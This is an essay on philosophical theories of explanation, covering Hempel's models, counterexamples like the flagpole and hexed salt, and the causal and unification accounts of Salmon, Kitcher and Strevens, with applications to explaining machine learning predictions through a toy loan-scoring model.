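# Does an explanation need a sequence of justifications? Accounts of explanation and their application to machine learning outputs

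## What does a request for an explanation ask for?

An explanation answers the question of why something is so or how it came to be so. People explain car crashes, eclipses and one another's moods, and most scientists would count explaining among their aims, alongside describing and predicting. Philosophers disagree about what makes a true account an explanation. A short remark such as "the road was icy" can explain a crash, which counts against the natural idea that an explanation has to take its audience through a sequence of steps in which the earlier ones justify the later ones, as a proof in geometry does. The disagreement matters in practice now that banks and hospitals use computer systems that learn from data. People want to know why such a system gave its answer, and whoever has to tell them needs some idea of what would count as an explanation.

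Philosophers have long suspected that justifying a claim differs from explaining it. Aristotle distinguished syllogisms that give scientific understanding from those that do not, and in the seventeenth century the *Port-Royal Logic* distinguished demonstrations that only convince from those that also enlighten. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, most people think of explaining something as finding its cause, and the idea that explanation deserves its own analysis took hold only in the twentieth century.

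That literature has two Latin terms for the parts of an explanation. The explanandum is the thing to be explained, and the explanans is what somebody offers to explain it. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), a history of the subject for people who work on explainable AI, connects explanation with an old contrast between "knowledge that" and "knowledge why". The philosopher of science Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), takes an example from John Dewey that illustrates both distinctions. While washing dishes, Dewey lifted some glasses out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew for a while, stopped, and went back in. The bubbles' movement is the explanandum, and Dewey knew that it happened just by looking. His explanans was that he had trapped cool air under the glasses, that the hot glass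 warmed the air and made it expand, and that the air shrank again as the glass cooled.

People often ask for an explanation of the northern lights, or of the tides, without saying what about them needs explaining. Hempel holds that such a request has a clear meaning only once somebody says which fact is in question, for example that the northern lights normally appear only at high latitudes, or that they grow brighter and more frequent when sunspots peak. These are different explananda and may need different explanations. Likewise, "explain the crash" could mean explain why there was a crash at all, why it happened at that bend, or why the driver survived.

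### Two kinds of why-question

Suppose a forecaster says that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic, and a listener asks why. The listener probably wants evidence, since the hurricane has not veered yet and there may be nothing to explain. Or suppose somebody says of a dead man, "He must have died of a heart attack", and is asked why. The person asking wants evidence that it was a heart attack rather than a stroke, and is unlikely to want an account of what causes heart attacks.

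Both examples are Hempel's. He calls questions like these reason-seeking, or epistemic, and suggests they are better worded as "What reasons are there for believing that *p*?", where *p* stands for the statement at issue. An explanation-seeking question has the form "Why is it the case that *p*?" Someone who asks it normally already takes *p* to be true and wants to know what accounts for it, whereas someone who asks the epistemic question doesn't assume that *p* is true.

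Hempel thought that explanation and justification were connected in one direction only. An adequate explanation of an event, he held, gives us reason to expect it, so the explanans would give grounds for belief to someone who had doubted that the event occurred. This claim is contentious and tied to his theory that explanations are a kind of argument. Even on his view, grounds for believing something need not explain it. Measurements can give excellent grounds for believing that the earth's magnetic field varies over the day and over much longer periods, without showing why it does. Experiments can strongly support the claim that a chemical stops cancer cells from growing, without explaining why it does.

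English does little to distinguish the questions, since "thus" and "because" appear in both explanations and arguments, as Govier points out in *Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different*, a chapter first published in 1987. "She got much more exercise; thus she lost weight" explains a fact that nobody disputes. "Public accountability is essential; thus the censorship board should record its meetings" argues for something that the board may well dispute. Govier looks for the difference in what people already believe. She quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, for whom a proof transfers conviction from its premises to its conclusion, so it has to start from premises that people accept. An explanation can start from a hypothesis that nobody believes yet, and the hypothesis may gain support by explaining well. In Dewey's kitchen example, he had to suppose the cool air to explain the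 bubbles he could see.

Govier allows exceptions, because people look for arguments for things they already accept, and some proofs both establish a result and explain it. S. N. Thomas, the author of a logic textbook, went further and dropped the distinction between arguments and explanations for teaching purposes, because so many passages both justify and explain. *Reasons Why Arguments And Explanations Are Different* (2014), a conference reply with the same title as Govier's chapter, grants that explaining and justifying are different acts but doubts that they have different products, since the same reasons in the same logical arrangement might serve for both.

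Sometimes they do. But that doesn't make the two questions the same, and a case that Govier borrows from the philosopher Wesley Salmon seems to show that they are different. Doctor Smith has predicted that Susan will catch measles, and doctors are almost always right about such things. The prediction is a good reason to believe that Susan will catch measles, but it doesn't explain why she will, since she won't fall ill *because* the doctor said so.

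Requests for explanation proper can be divided further. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, takes the distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. "Why?" can mean "how come?", which asks for the process that led to something, or "what for?", which asks for its purpose. Planets are round because of physics and for no purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to be. This distinction is easy to confuse with Hempel's because both involve the word "reason". But the roundness is a settled fact in both examples, and a designer's reason for making something round is not a reason for us to believe that it is round.

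### The act and the information

"Explanation" can also mean either an act or a body of information. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, illustrates the difference with two sets of questions from Sylvain Bromberger. An act of explaining is something one person does for another at a certain time and place, so we can ask how long it took, who gave it, and whether anyone interrupted. A body of information might be passed on many times or never, and we can ask whether anybody knows it, who thought of it first, and whether it is very complicated. Lewis thinks it might even be information that no sentence of finite length could express. When Sherlock Holmes solves a crime and keeps the solution to himself, he has the information but has performed no act of explaining.

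Explanatory information can be false or insufficient. An act of explaining can also fail because the listener already knew all of the information. The difference between the act and the information matters when asking whether an explanation needs a sequence of justifications, because a speaker may leave out nearly everything. "It was the ice" is a complete utterance, and in most conversations a good one, but the information it draws on may still contain a sequence of steps.

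### One crash and three sequences

"A sequence of justifications" could mean a causal chain, a chain of grounds for belief, or a derivation. Lewis's example of a car crash helps distinguish these meanings. In it, the road is icy, one tyre is bald, the driver is drunk, and another car is coming round a blind corner.

A causal chain is a series of events in which each event is among the causes of the next. Here the blind corner and the oncoming car cause a swerve. The swerve, the bald tyre and the ice cause a skid. The skid and the driver's drunkenness cause him to brake, which makes matters worse, and the car crashes. Lewis warns that any such account has gaps, because the real process was continuous and there were other events between any two in the account. The chains also branch, since the same reckless upbringing may be a cause of both the drinking and the neglected tyre.

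An insurance clerk who has never seen the road has a claim form, a garage invoice for a crushed wing, and a police report that places the wreck at the bend. These give her plenty of grounds for belief, which are considerations that support believing something is so, whether or not they explain why. The invoice supports the claim form, and the police report supports both. She can be as sure of the crash as anyone who was there. But every document dates from after the crash, so none of them can have caused it, and if the file contains nothing else, she may have no idea why it happened.

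A derivation is a sequence of statements in which each is a premise or follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. Suppose an investigator finds that a car slid 45 metres over level ice with its wheels locked before it hit anything. The mechanics of sliding bodies implies that the car was doing at least √(2*μgd*) when the slide began, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *d* the length of the slide. If *μ* is 0.1 and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, that comes to about 9.4 metres per second, or 34 kilometres an hour. This derivation gives the investigator grounds for a belief about the speed, but it does not follow the causes, because the length of the slide did not make the car go that fast.

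A derivation need not even provide useful grounds for believing its conclusion. "The car skidded and crashed" entails that the car crashed. Hempel makes the same point with the bubbles. That they grew and then shrank entails that they grew, but it doesn't explain why they grew. In both cases, nobody who doubted the conclusion would accept the premise.

The causal story is not a derivation as it stands, because it includes no rule that leads from the skid to the crash, and many cars skid without hitting anything. It also doesn't give its hearers evidence that the crash happened, since they already knew that and may be much less sure about the drinking. Hempel would object that the story explains the crash only because it tacitly relies on general laws that connect its stages. Much of the dispute over his theory is about whether he is right.

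The word "justification" fits some of these sequences better than others. It fits grounds for belief best. In a derivation, a rule justifies writing down each new line, given the lines above it. But a swerve causes a skid rather than justifying it. So someone who insists that every explanation contains a sequence of justifications may mean only that every explanation traces causes, in which case "justification" is a poor word for it.

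### Necessary or sufficient?

For each kind of sequence, we need to find out whether it is necessary for an explanation and whether it is sufficient. A single explanation that lacks the sequence would show that it isn't necessary, and a single example that has the sequence but explains nothing would show that it isn't sufficient.

A sequence of justifications doesn't seem sufficient for an explanation, at least when the sequence is a derivation or a set of grounds. "The car skidded and crashed, so it crashed" is a derivation and the clerk's file is a set of grounds, but neither explains the crash. These examples don't count for much against serious proposals, which add conditions. Hempel, for example, requires that the premises include a law and that the derivation need it. The interesting question is then whether a sequence that meets the extra conditions is sufficient.

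It is harder to test whether a sequence of justifications is necessary, because a defender can always reply that the missing steps exist and the speaker left them out. The distinction between the act of explaining and the information given helps a little. A counterexample must show that the information would still explain if there were no further steps, not just that nobody recited them. Lewis raises another difficulty, which affects any attempt to give strict necessary and sufficient conditions. People are as willing to call an unsatisfactory explanation a bad explanation as they are to say it is no explanation at all. Some counterexamples are clear, but others depend on which of these descriptions one prefers.

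### Models, parameters and predictions

In machine learning, the explanandum is usually something that a model did. A model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. Its designers fix the function's general form but leave certain numbers, called parameters, open. The function is *learned* because a training procedure sets the parameters, adjusting them, usually in many small steps, until the outputs match a collection of examples well enough.

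A toy model for loans shows the parts. It takes an applicant's income and debt, both in tens of thousands, and computes

*h* = max(0, 0.5 × income − 1 × debt)

score = 2 × *h* − 0.5

The bank lends if the score is above zero. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 gets *h* = 1 and a score of 1.5, and receives the loan. With the same income and a debt of 3, the subtraction gives −1, so *h* is 0, the score is −0.5, and the bank refuses. The parameters 0.5, −1, 2 and −0.5 are the same for every applicant. The number *h* is an activation, a number that the model computes on the way from input to output, and it changes with the applicant.

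A neural network is a model built from many such small computations, arranged in layers, with the activations of one layer feeding the next. Large networks have billions of parameters. Buijsman, who writes on how explainable AI systems have to be, observes that we have access to the operations by which a network gets from input to output. But there are too many operations to survey, and a single one is hard to interpret on its own. In the toy model we could perhaps call *h* "spare income", but activations in a large network seldom have such an obvious name.

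People in machine learning call a model's output a prediction even when it has nothing to do with the future, such as the label "cat" for a photograph. Often the output is a set of probabilities, such as 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". A language model, for example, takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To get a whole answer, a program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred runs.

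*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) phrases the usual request for an explanation of a model as "why did model *f* predict *y* on input *x*?" In Hempel's terms, this is an explanation-seeking question, because nobody doubts that the model returned *y*. A loan officer who wonders whether the applicant really would fail to repay is asking for grounds to believe the prediction, and a full explanation of why the model made it might not give her any.

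## Is an explanation an argument?

Hempel thought that every scientific explanation, when stated in full, is an argument with the explanandum as its conclusion. If he was right, explanations contain a sequence of justifications, because the premises of a good argument give grounds for believing its conclusion. Few philosophers now accept his theory as it stands, but many later theories started as attempts to repair or replace it. Philosophers still usually test new theories against the examples that caused trouble for his.

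He published the first version with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, and it covered only explanations that use laws without exceptions. In the 1960s he added an account of explanations that use statistical laws.

### Deriving the soap bubbles

A *deductive-nomological* explanation (from the Greek *nomos*, "law") derives the explanandum from general laws and particular facts. Hempel gives it this form:

```
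C1, C2, ..., Ck      (particular facts)
L1, L2, ..., Lr      (general laws)
--------------------
E                    (the explanandum)
```

The line means that *E* follows deductively from the statements above it.

In Dewey's soap bubble example, the particular facts include the heat of the suds and the film that soapy water formed between the plate and the rims of the tumblers. The laws include the gas laws and laws about how heat passes between bodies of different temperatures. Dewey gave no figures, but suppose that a tumbler trapped 300 millilitres of air at 20 degrees Celsius and the hot glass warmed it to 40 degrees. At constant pressure, the volume of a gas is proportional to its absolute temperature, so the air expanded to 300 × 313/293, or about 320 millilitres. The extra 20 millilitres had to go out under the rim, stretching the soap film into bubbles. The same law implies that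 the bubbles then shrank as the air cooled.

The argument must be valid, and deleting its laws must make it invalid. Adding the gas laws to the argument that the bubbles grew and then shrank, and therefore grew, doesn't make it an explanation, because the argument is valid without them. The premises must also be true, or else the explanation is only a potential one. Chemists once had a potential explanation of burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist.

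Some true generalisations aren't laws. If every member of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 is bald and Harry Smith is a member, it follows that he is bald, but his seat on the board doesn't explain his baldness. Hempel borrows a test from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which is whether a generalisation supports claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. The gas law supports the claim that the oxygen in a certain cylinder would have expanded if somebody had heated it, but the generalisation about the board doesn't support the claim that Robert Crocker would be bald if he were a member. Hempel admits that this test doesn't define a law, since such claims are themselves notoriously hard to analyse.

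Laws can also be explained. For instance, Newton's theory explains why falling bodies obey Galileo's law of free fall, although the two strictly conflict. In Newton's theory, a body's acceleration increases very slightly as it approaches the ground, while Galileo took it to be constant. Deriving Galileo's law from Newton's theory therefore shows only that the law is very nearly true over short distances, and Hempel calls the derivation an approximate explanation.

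Hempel counts causal explanations as deductive-nomological, at least implicitly. He agrees that the warming of the air caused the bubbles to grow, but he thinks that when we say one event caused another, we imply that some law connects events of those kinds.

### Penicillin and probability

John Jones had a severe streptococcal infection, took large doses of penicillin, and recovered. The penicillin seems to explain his recovery, yet there is no law that penicillin cures every such infection. The most we can say is that it cures a high proportion of them. Hempel therefore describes a second kind of explanation, the *inductive-statistical* kind:

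```
p(R, S·P) is close to 1
Sj · Pj
==================== [makes practically certain]
Rj
```

Here *j* is Jones's case, *S* is having the infection, *P* is taking penicillin, and *R* is recovering. The top line means that recovery is very probable among cases of infection treated with penicillin. The double line means that the conclusion doesn't follow deductively, and the words in brackets show how strongly the premises support it.

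Sometimes we can replace those words with a number. If the probability of drawing a white ball from an urn is 0.999, the premises give that much support to the conclusion that a particular draw produced a white ball. Hempel wants the number to be fairly close to 1, though he thinks any exact minimum would be arbitrary. So a coin's probability of one half of landing heads can't explain why it landed heads on a particular toss. It can help explain why 10,000 tosses produced between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, because the probability of that is over 0.95.

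Statistical arguments with true premises can support opposite conclusions, which deductive ones can't. Suppose we explain Jones's recovery from a streptococcus infection by the high rate of recovery among people who take penicillin, as he did. Some strains resist penicillin, and few people infected with one recover after taking it. If Jones had a resistant strain, another argument of the same form, also with true premises, makes it practically certain that he did *not* recover. Hempel also imagines asking why it was warm and sunny in Stanford on 27 November. Suppose 95 per cent of November days there are warm and sunny, which would seem to explain it. But suppose also that the day before was cold and rainy, and that only 20 per cent of days that follow such days are warm and sunny. Then an explanation would have been available whether or not the 27th was warm and sunny.

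He responds with the requirement of maximal specificity. Roughly, an acceptable statistical explanation has to take account of all the available information that would change the probability. Whether something counts as an explanation therefore depends on what scientists know at the time. This kind of dependence is familiar for grounds for belief, since how strongly a symptom supports a diagnosis depends on what else the doctor knows. It is much stranger for explanation, because either the penicillin had something to do with Jones's recovery or it didn't, and it's hard to see how the answer could depend on whether anybody had studied the bacteria.

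Hempel can't say that the sequence of justifications in every explanation is a derivation, because in the statistical cases the conclusion, such as Jones's recovery, doesn't follow deductively from the premises. According to Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, Hempel treats both deductive and statistical explanations as arguments, which are made of language and have premises and a conclusion. The premises are grounds for believing the conclusion in both kinds, but they entail it only in the deductive kind.

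### Why an explanation might have to give grounds for belief

Hempel observes that many explanations look like arguments, and he has a reason for thinking that explanations must supply grounds for belief. We can set out his reasoning in steps.

1. An acceptable answer to "Why did *X* happen?" has to give us adequate reason to say "That explains it."
2. It gives us adequate reason to say this only if it shows that we should have expected *X*, with certainty or at least with high probability.
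3. Information that shows we should have expected *X* is good grounds for believing that *X* happened.
4. So an acceptable answer always contains good grounds for believing that *X* happened, and somebody who had the information early enough could have used it to predict *X*.

He doesn't think that people give explanations in order to provide these grounds, only that an adequate explanation can't help providing them.

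The grounds may also be only potential, meaning that nobody is in a position to use them. Suppose an astronomer explains the dark lines in a star's spectrum by saying that its atmosphere contains hydrogen, helium and calcium, which absorb light at those wavelengths. The lines may be an indispensable part of her evidence that the star contains those elements. It would then be circular to use the elements to convince someone who doubted that the lines existed. But the explanation isn't circular, because it isn't meant to establish that the lines exist, and the lines aren't among its premises. Hempel calls explanations like this *self-evidencing*. He deals similarly with Scriven's example of a man who kills his wife out of jealousy, where we know that the jealousy was strong enough to drive him to murder only because he committed one. Hempel says that anyone who had known beforehand how strong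 the jealousy was could have predicted the killing, which is all his condition requires.

So even on Hempel's theory, an explanation need not justify anything to anybody. This is an important concession to people who think explaining and justifying are different activities. His theory still connects the two, but rather abstractly, in that the premises of an explanation would be grounds for the conclusion *if* we could establish them independently.

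Step 2 is the contentious one. Anyone who thinks improbable events also have explanations will reject it. Hempel defends it mostly by appealing to what it would be reasonable to say. Some of its plausibility may come from deterministic examples, where a full list of causes would have let us predict the effect.

It also doesn't follow from step 4 that an explanation *is* an argument. Explanatory information might always be enough for somebody to construct an argument without being an argument itself, just as a good map lets us work out the distance between any two towns on it without being a calculation. Lewis, for example, counts a body of information about causes as an explanation whether or not anybody has arranged it into premises and a conclusion.

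### Shortened explanations and shortened proofs

A cook who says the butter melted because she put it in a hot pan mentions no laws, and she doesn't seem to have given an argument. Hempel would call her explanation *elliptical* because it leaves out laws and facts that she and her listener take for granted. Adding them would make it a deductive-nomological explanation.

Hempel defends his models by comparing them to the logician's definition of a proof. Logicians define a proof in a formal system precisely, but the proofs that mathematicians publish rarely satisfy the definition, because they skip steps and use premises without stating them. Logicians still accept the definition, which shows why a published proof works and provides a standard for criticising one that doesn't. Hempel intends his models to do the same for explanations, not to describe what scientists write down, still less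 everything that people call explaining, such as explaining how to bake a cake.

The comparison also helps him answer the objection that an explanation may satisfy one person and baffle another. A man noticed that his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. He only needed to be told that the television was directly under the thermostat, warming it and shutting off the heating. Someone who didn't know what a thermostat does would need to hear more. Similarly, a beginner may accept a proof that a mathematician would reject, or fail to follow one that she finds illuminating, but logicians can still define proof without mentioning anybody's beliefs.

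Some incomplete explanations can't be completed just by adding what everybody takes for granted. Freud dated a September note "Thursday, October 20th", and explained this by his wish that a patient due on that day would come sooner. Even if we add a law that slips of the pen always express a strong wish when there is one, it follows only that Freud would make *some* slip that expressed the wish, not that he would write that particular date. Hempel calls this a *partial* explanation, and he thinks psychoanalysts and historians often offer partial explanations as though they were complete. He also allows for *explanation sketches*, which are vaguer still and only outline an argument that further research might fill in.

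The comparison with proofs is persuasive when somebody could supply the missing steps, as an expert could for the butter. But suppose we say that a dropped cigarette set fire to a haystack. Hempel concedes that nobody can yet fully state the conditions under which a burning cigarette ignites hay. On his view, we are saying that such conditions exist, that this haystack met them, and that a law connects them with fires. He compares this to a note that there is treasure hidden somewhere. Mathematicians would be suspicious of a proof that nobody could expand, but we can be quite sure about the cigarette without knowing how to expand the explanation. This is one reason Scriven denied that laws are part of such explanations.

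### The flagpole

Suppose that we grant Hempel all the missing premises. We can then ask whether an argument that meets his conditions is always an explanation.

A flagpole 10 metres high stands on level ground, and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the pole, its shadow and the ray that grazes the top of the pole form a right-angled triangle, so

shadow = height / tan 45° = 10 / 1 = 10 metres.

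This derivation has a law and two particular facts as premises, and it explains why the shadow is 10 metres long. But we can rearrange the equation:

height = shadow × tan 45° = 10 × 1 = 10 metres.

Now the length of the shadow is a premise and the height of the pole is the conclusion. Like the original argument, this one is valid, has true premises and depends on the law. A surveyor might use it to measure a pole she couldn't climb. Yet hardly anybody would say that the pole is 10 metres high *because* its shadow is 10 metres long. We could also derive the sun's position from the pole and its shadow, but nobody thinks that the pole explains the sun's position.

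The surveyor has a derivation of the pole's height and excellent grounds for believing its conclusion, but she has no explanation of the height. The example therefore counts against the view that either one is enough for an explanation. Unlike the empty argument about the bubbles, her derivation satisfies Hempel's extra conditions.

In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate, Salmon attributes the flagpole example to Bromberger. Salmon thinks the asymmetry comes from causation, because the pole's height causes the shadow's length, not the other way round.

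Hempel himself had discussed a similar case. The period *t* of a simple pendulum depends on its length *l* and the acceleration due to gravity *g*:

*t* = 2π√(*l*/*g*)

A pendulum 1 metre long takes about 2 seconds to swing back and forth, which is its period. We can derive the period from the length or the length from the period, but people are much more willing to call the first derivation an explanation. Hempel considers whether this is because we can change the length at will and so control the period. He replies that we can also change the period at will, by changing the length. He concludes that common sense gives no clear grounds for preferring one derivation to the other.

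That reply doesn't seem good enough, because it assumes that the pendulum stays where it is. On the moon, where *g* is about 1.6 metres per second squared, the same pendulum would still be 1 metre long but would take about 5 seconds to complete a swing. We can therefore change the period without changing the length, but if gravity stays the same, we can't change the length without changing the period.

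A similar problem arises about time. An astronomer can use the laws of celestial mechanics to derive a lunar eclipse from the positions of the earth, sun and moon before the eclipse. She can derive it equally well from their positions after it, but, as Salmon notes, hardly anyone would accept this as an explanation. Hempel considered requiring the explanatory facts to come first, but decided against it, partly because of the principle in optics that light going from *A* to *B* takes the path that needs the least time. We can use this principle to derive that a beam passed through a point *C* on the way, but one of our premises is that it later arrived at *B*. Hempel couldn't see why we should deny that this explains anything, or exactly what people mean when they insist that an explanation must cite what "brought about" the event.

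Requiring an explanation to cite earlier events wouldn't be enough. Salmon assumes, for the sake of argument, that a storm always follows a sharp drop in atmospheric pressure. We can then derive a storm from an earlier drop in the reading of a working barometer. But the drop in the reading doesn't explain the storm, because both are effects of the state of the atmosphere.

Hempel's medical example of this kind is Koplik spots, the small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict the later symptoms, but we wouldn't say that a child has a fever because of the spots. Hempel suggests that there may be no law here, because a doctor could perhaps produce the spots by injecting a little of the virus into the cheek without the child ever developing the full disease. Then "Koplik spots are always followed by measles" would be false, and the doctor's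 prediction wouldn't be a deductive-nomological explanation. This is a fair defence for measles and perhaps for barometers, but it doesn't help with the flagpole, because nobody doubts the law that both derivations use.

### Birth control pills and hexed salt

Other counterexamples have premises that are true but irrelevant. In the most famous one, a man regularly takes his wife's birth control pills for a year and doesn't become pregnant. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so we can derive the outcome from a true generalisation and a particular fact, but the pills don't explain it. The philosopher Henry Kyburg supplied another example. Somebody casts a dissolving spell on a sample of table salt and puts it in water, and it dissolves. All hexed table salt dissolves in water, so the derivation is valid, but it doesn't explain why the salt dissolved, because the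 salt would have dissolved without the spell.

These arguments satisfy Hempel's requirement that the derivation must need its laws. If we delete the generalisation about men who take the pills, nothing follows from the fact that this man took them. The generalisations are also hard to dismiss as accidental, because they pass Goodman's test, which the claim about the school board fails. If some other man had taken the pills, he wouldn't have become pregnant, and if somebody had hexed the salt in the next jar, it would still have dissolved in water.

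Salmon drew a general conclusion from such cases. His essay *A Third Dogma of Empiricism* (1997), which first appeared in 1977, is an attack on the idea that explanations are arguments. Among other things, he asks why irrelevant premises are harmless in an argument but fatal in an explanation. If we add "and somebody hexed it" to the premises of a valid argument that the salt will dissolve, the argument is still valid. If we tell a child that the salt dissolved because it was salt, it was in water, and somebody hexed it, we have misled her. He also asks why explanations should have to respect the direction of time when arguments don't. There is nothing wrong with arguing from this morning's footprints to last night's burglar, but the footprints don't explain why the burglar came. (A further question, about events with low probabilities, challenges step 2 of Hempel's reasoning.)

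A defender of Hempel might answer that explanations are a special kind of argument, with their own conditions. Barristers, for example, still give arguments even though courts exclude some premises that logicians would allow. I think this answer is legitimate but incomplete, because the defender still has to state the conditions. If they are conditions about causes, it is unclear what the argument contributes.

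Salmon gave up the idea that an explanation is an argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, he held that to explain a phenomenon is to exhibit the causal mechanisms responsible for it. This solves the flagpole problem, but irrelevance is harder to rule out. *Discussion* (1995), an article on Salmon's theory, argues that his network of causal processes and interactions isn't rich enough to determine what is relevant to what. For example, when a snooker player pots a ball, her cue pushes the white ball and also leaves a little chalk on it. The push helps explain why the other ball went into the pocket, but the chalk doesn't, although both came from the cue in the same collision. So an account of explanation that abandons derivations still needs a way to distinguish relevant causal factors from irrelevant ones.

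### Keeping the derivation

Bromberger made an early attempt to keep the derivation but restrict the laws it can use. As Salmon reports it, Bromberger held that we ask why something is so when it seems to break a general rule, and that a correct answer cites the exception. Take the rule "No simple pendulum has a period of 2 seconds." It is false, but adding "unless it is 1 metre long" makes it true at a given place on earth. So the length explains the period. To explain the length by the period, we would need "No pendulum is 1 metre long unless it has a period of 2 seconds", which is false because a pendulum that hangs still can be 1 metre long. Salmon credits Paul Teller with showing that this solution fails even for the deductive explanations Bromberger had in mind. Two later proposals have had more influence.

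Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), holds that an argument explains because it belongs to the set of arguments that best unifies everything we accept, not on its own merits. Arguments unify our beliefs by sharing a pattern, roughly a form with gaps and instructions for filling them. One pattern in Newtonian mechanics derives a body's acceleration by dividing the force on it by its mass. We can fill in the gaps for an apple, a cannonball or the moon. The best set of arguments yields as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible, and the patterns must strictly limit what can go in the gaps. Otherwise we could derive everything we believe from the single pattern "God wills that ___, and whatever God wills happens, so ___."

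Kitcher can then reject the hexed-salt explanation because chemists already have a pattern that derives the dissolving of salt from its composition, whether or not the salt is hexed. Adding a pattern about spells would give us one more pattern and no new conclusions. He treats the flagpole similarly. We can derive the sizes of most things from how they came to exist and what has happened to them since, including objects in the dark, which cast no shadows. Adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us no new conclusions, and if we used it instead, we could no longer derive the sizes of objects in the dark.

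This gives the right verdicts, but possibly for the wrong reason. Some objects seem to be in the dark only by luck, and lighting them all wouldn't make a flagpole's shadow explain its height. The eclipse is a bigger problem for Kitcher. Eric Barnes objected in 1992 that in Newtonian mechanics we can derive earlier states of a system from later ones as easily as the reverse. A pattern that runs backwards in time therefore seems to unify as much as one that runs forwards, and Kitcher has no reason to prefer the forward one. He can't reply that later positions of the moon don't cause earlier eclipses, because he thinks our judgments about causes depend on which derivations unify best.

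Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), requires each step of the derivation to correspond to a real causal influence, so the premises must entail the explanandum by following the process that produced it. The surveyor's derivation fails this test because the shadow has no influence on the pole. If a derivation passes, Strevens then removes every premise it doesn't need.

Suppose somebody stirs 5 grams of hexed salt into a litre of water at 20 degrees in a blue beaker. We start with premises about all of this and about how water separates the ions in a salt crystal. The premises still entail that the salt dissolved if we leave out the spell and the colour of the beaker, so we remove both. If we take out the water, the derivation fails, so the water stays. Then we make the remaining premises less specific where we can. A litre of water at that temperature dissolves about 360 grams of table salt,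 so we can replace "5 grams" with "less than 350 grams". The final premises state the factors that made a difference.

Hempel also wanted explanations to contain only laws that the derivation needs, but his requirement didn't exclude the spell. Strevens's requirement excludes it, because a generalisation that mentions the spell isn't enough to make the spell indispensable. "All hexed salt dissolves" mentions the spell but doesn't describe a process by which it affects the salt.

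Strevens tests whether a factor made a difference by removing it from the derivation, rather than by asking whether the event would have happened without it. A wartime example from Michael Scriven shows why. An aircraft releases an atom bomb over a bridge, but before the bomb arrives, saboteurs destroy the bridge with 1,000 kilograms of dynamite. The bomb would have destroyed the bridge anyway, so on the second test the dynamite made no difference. But the derivation may use only true premises, and without the dynamite these no longer entail that the bridge was destroyed. To derive this from the bomb, we would have to assume that the bridge was still standing when the blast reached it, which is false, as Hempel had already pointed out in reply to Scriven.

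Strevens's instruction to make premises less specific can make an explanation worse. Instead of "saboteurs set off dynamite on the bridge", we could write "saboteurs set off dynamite on the bridge or a battleship rammed its piers hard enough to bring it down". This is true and less specific, and it still entails that the bridge fell, but it is a worse explanation. To avoid this, Strevens adds a requirement of *cohesion*, which means that all the ways in which the premises could be true must involve much the same kind of causal process. He must then say when two processes are of the same kind without relying on our sense of what makes a good explanation, because that is what he is trying to analyse.

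Even if he can provide one, his theory gives only limited support to the idea that explanations consist of justifications. The premises about the dynamite entail that the bridge fell, so they would give us grounds for believing it if we had any doubt. But the surveyor's premises are equally good grounds for believing that the flagpole is 10 metres high. On Strevens's account, only the premises about the dynamite explain their conclusion, because only that derivation follows a causal chain.

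## Can something explain without a chain of steps?

Deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow doesn't explain the height, so a derivation isn't sufficient for an explanation. Scriven argued in 1959 that it isn't necessary either. In his example, you reach for a dictionary, your knee catches the edge of the table, and a bottle of ink tips over and ruins the carpet. If somebody asks what happened to the carpet, you can tell them that you knocked over the ink. Scriven thought this was a complete explanation. A cave-man could have given it with as much certainty as a physicist who knows the laws of elasticity and inertia.

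Scriven called laws "role-justifying grounds", meaning that we can cite them if somebody challenges the claim that the knock explains the stain. Answering that challenge is different from answering "Why is there ink on the carpet?", and he thought that anyone who puts the laws into the explanation has confused the explanation with its grounds. He also doubted that we could produce a suitable law. An open bottle of ink will spill if you knock the table hard enough, but often the only sign that a knock was hard enough is that the ink spilled.

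### The law nobody mentions

Hempel replied that this explanation tacitly relies on laws, as the cook's remark about the butter does. Without those laws, he thought, we would learn from it only that the knock came before the stain.

He also thought that Scriven had drawn an arbitrary line. Suppose we say that an ice cube melted because it was floating in water at room temperature. This leaves out the laws of heat, but also the fact that the water stayed warm for long enough. If the laws are merely grounds for the explanation, not part of it, because we didn't mention them, then the same should be true of the unmentioned facts, and it becomes unclear which facts belong to the explanation itself.

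The cave-man might believe that any opaque liquid will stain any cloth. He would then expect mercury to stain a rug, and ink to stain a fabric treated to resist it. If his explanation depends on that belief, it depends on something false. Hempel admits that no known law would let us derive the exact size and shape of the stain, but he points out that the remark about the knock doesn't explain them either.

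Scriven thought people could simply be good at identifying causes, a skill they learn and others can test. Hempel agreed that a garage mechanic may have this skill without knowing any laws. He compared the mechanic to a carpenter who can judge the area of a circle by eye but may be unable to define it mathematically. The mathematical definition still applies to the circles the carpenter judges.

This comparison shows that a causal claim might depend on a law that nobody involved can state, but not that the law is what helps anybody understand the stain. When you tell your housemate about your knee, she understands something new, but she can't state the law any better than before. Hempel might say that she now believes there is *some* law connecting the knock with the stain. But as he points out himself, roughly the same laws would apply if the cat had pushed the bottle over or a curtain had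 brushed against it. She presumably assumed all along that the stain had some lawful cause, and she learned from you that the cause was your knee and not the cat.

Lewis also objects that our ancestors seldom or never got the laws quite right, so they seldom or never had a correct deductive-nomological argument, but they knew a lot about what caused what. He suggests picking an event you think you understand and trying to write out a full argument for it that you can be moderately sure is correct. Usually we can only claim that such an argument exists. Hempel had compared an incomplete explanation to a note about hidden treasure. Lewis compares it instead to a few coins from a shipwreck whose treasure is scattered across the sea bed. We will never find it all, but each coin is worth having and may be a clue to where others are.

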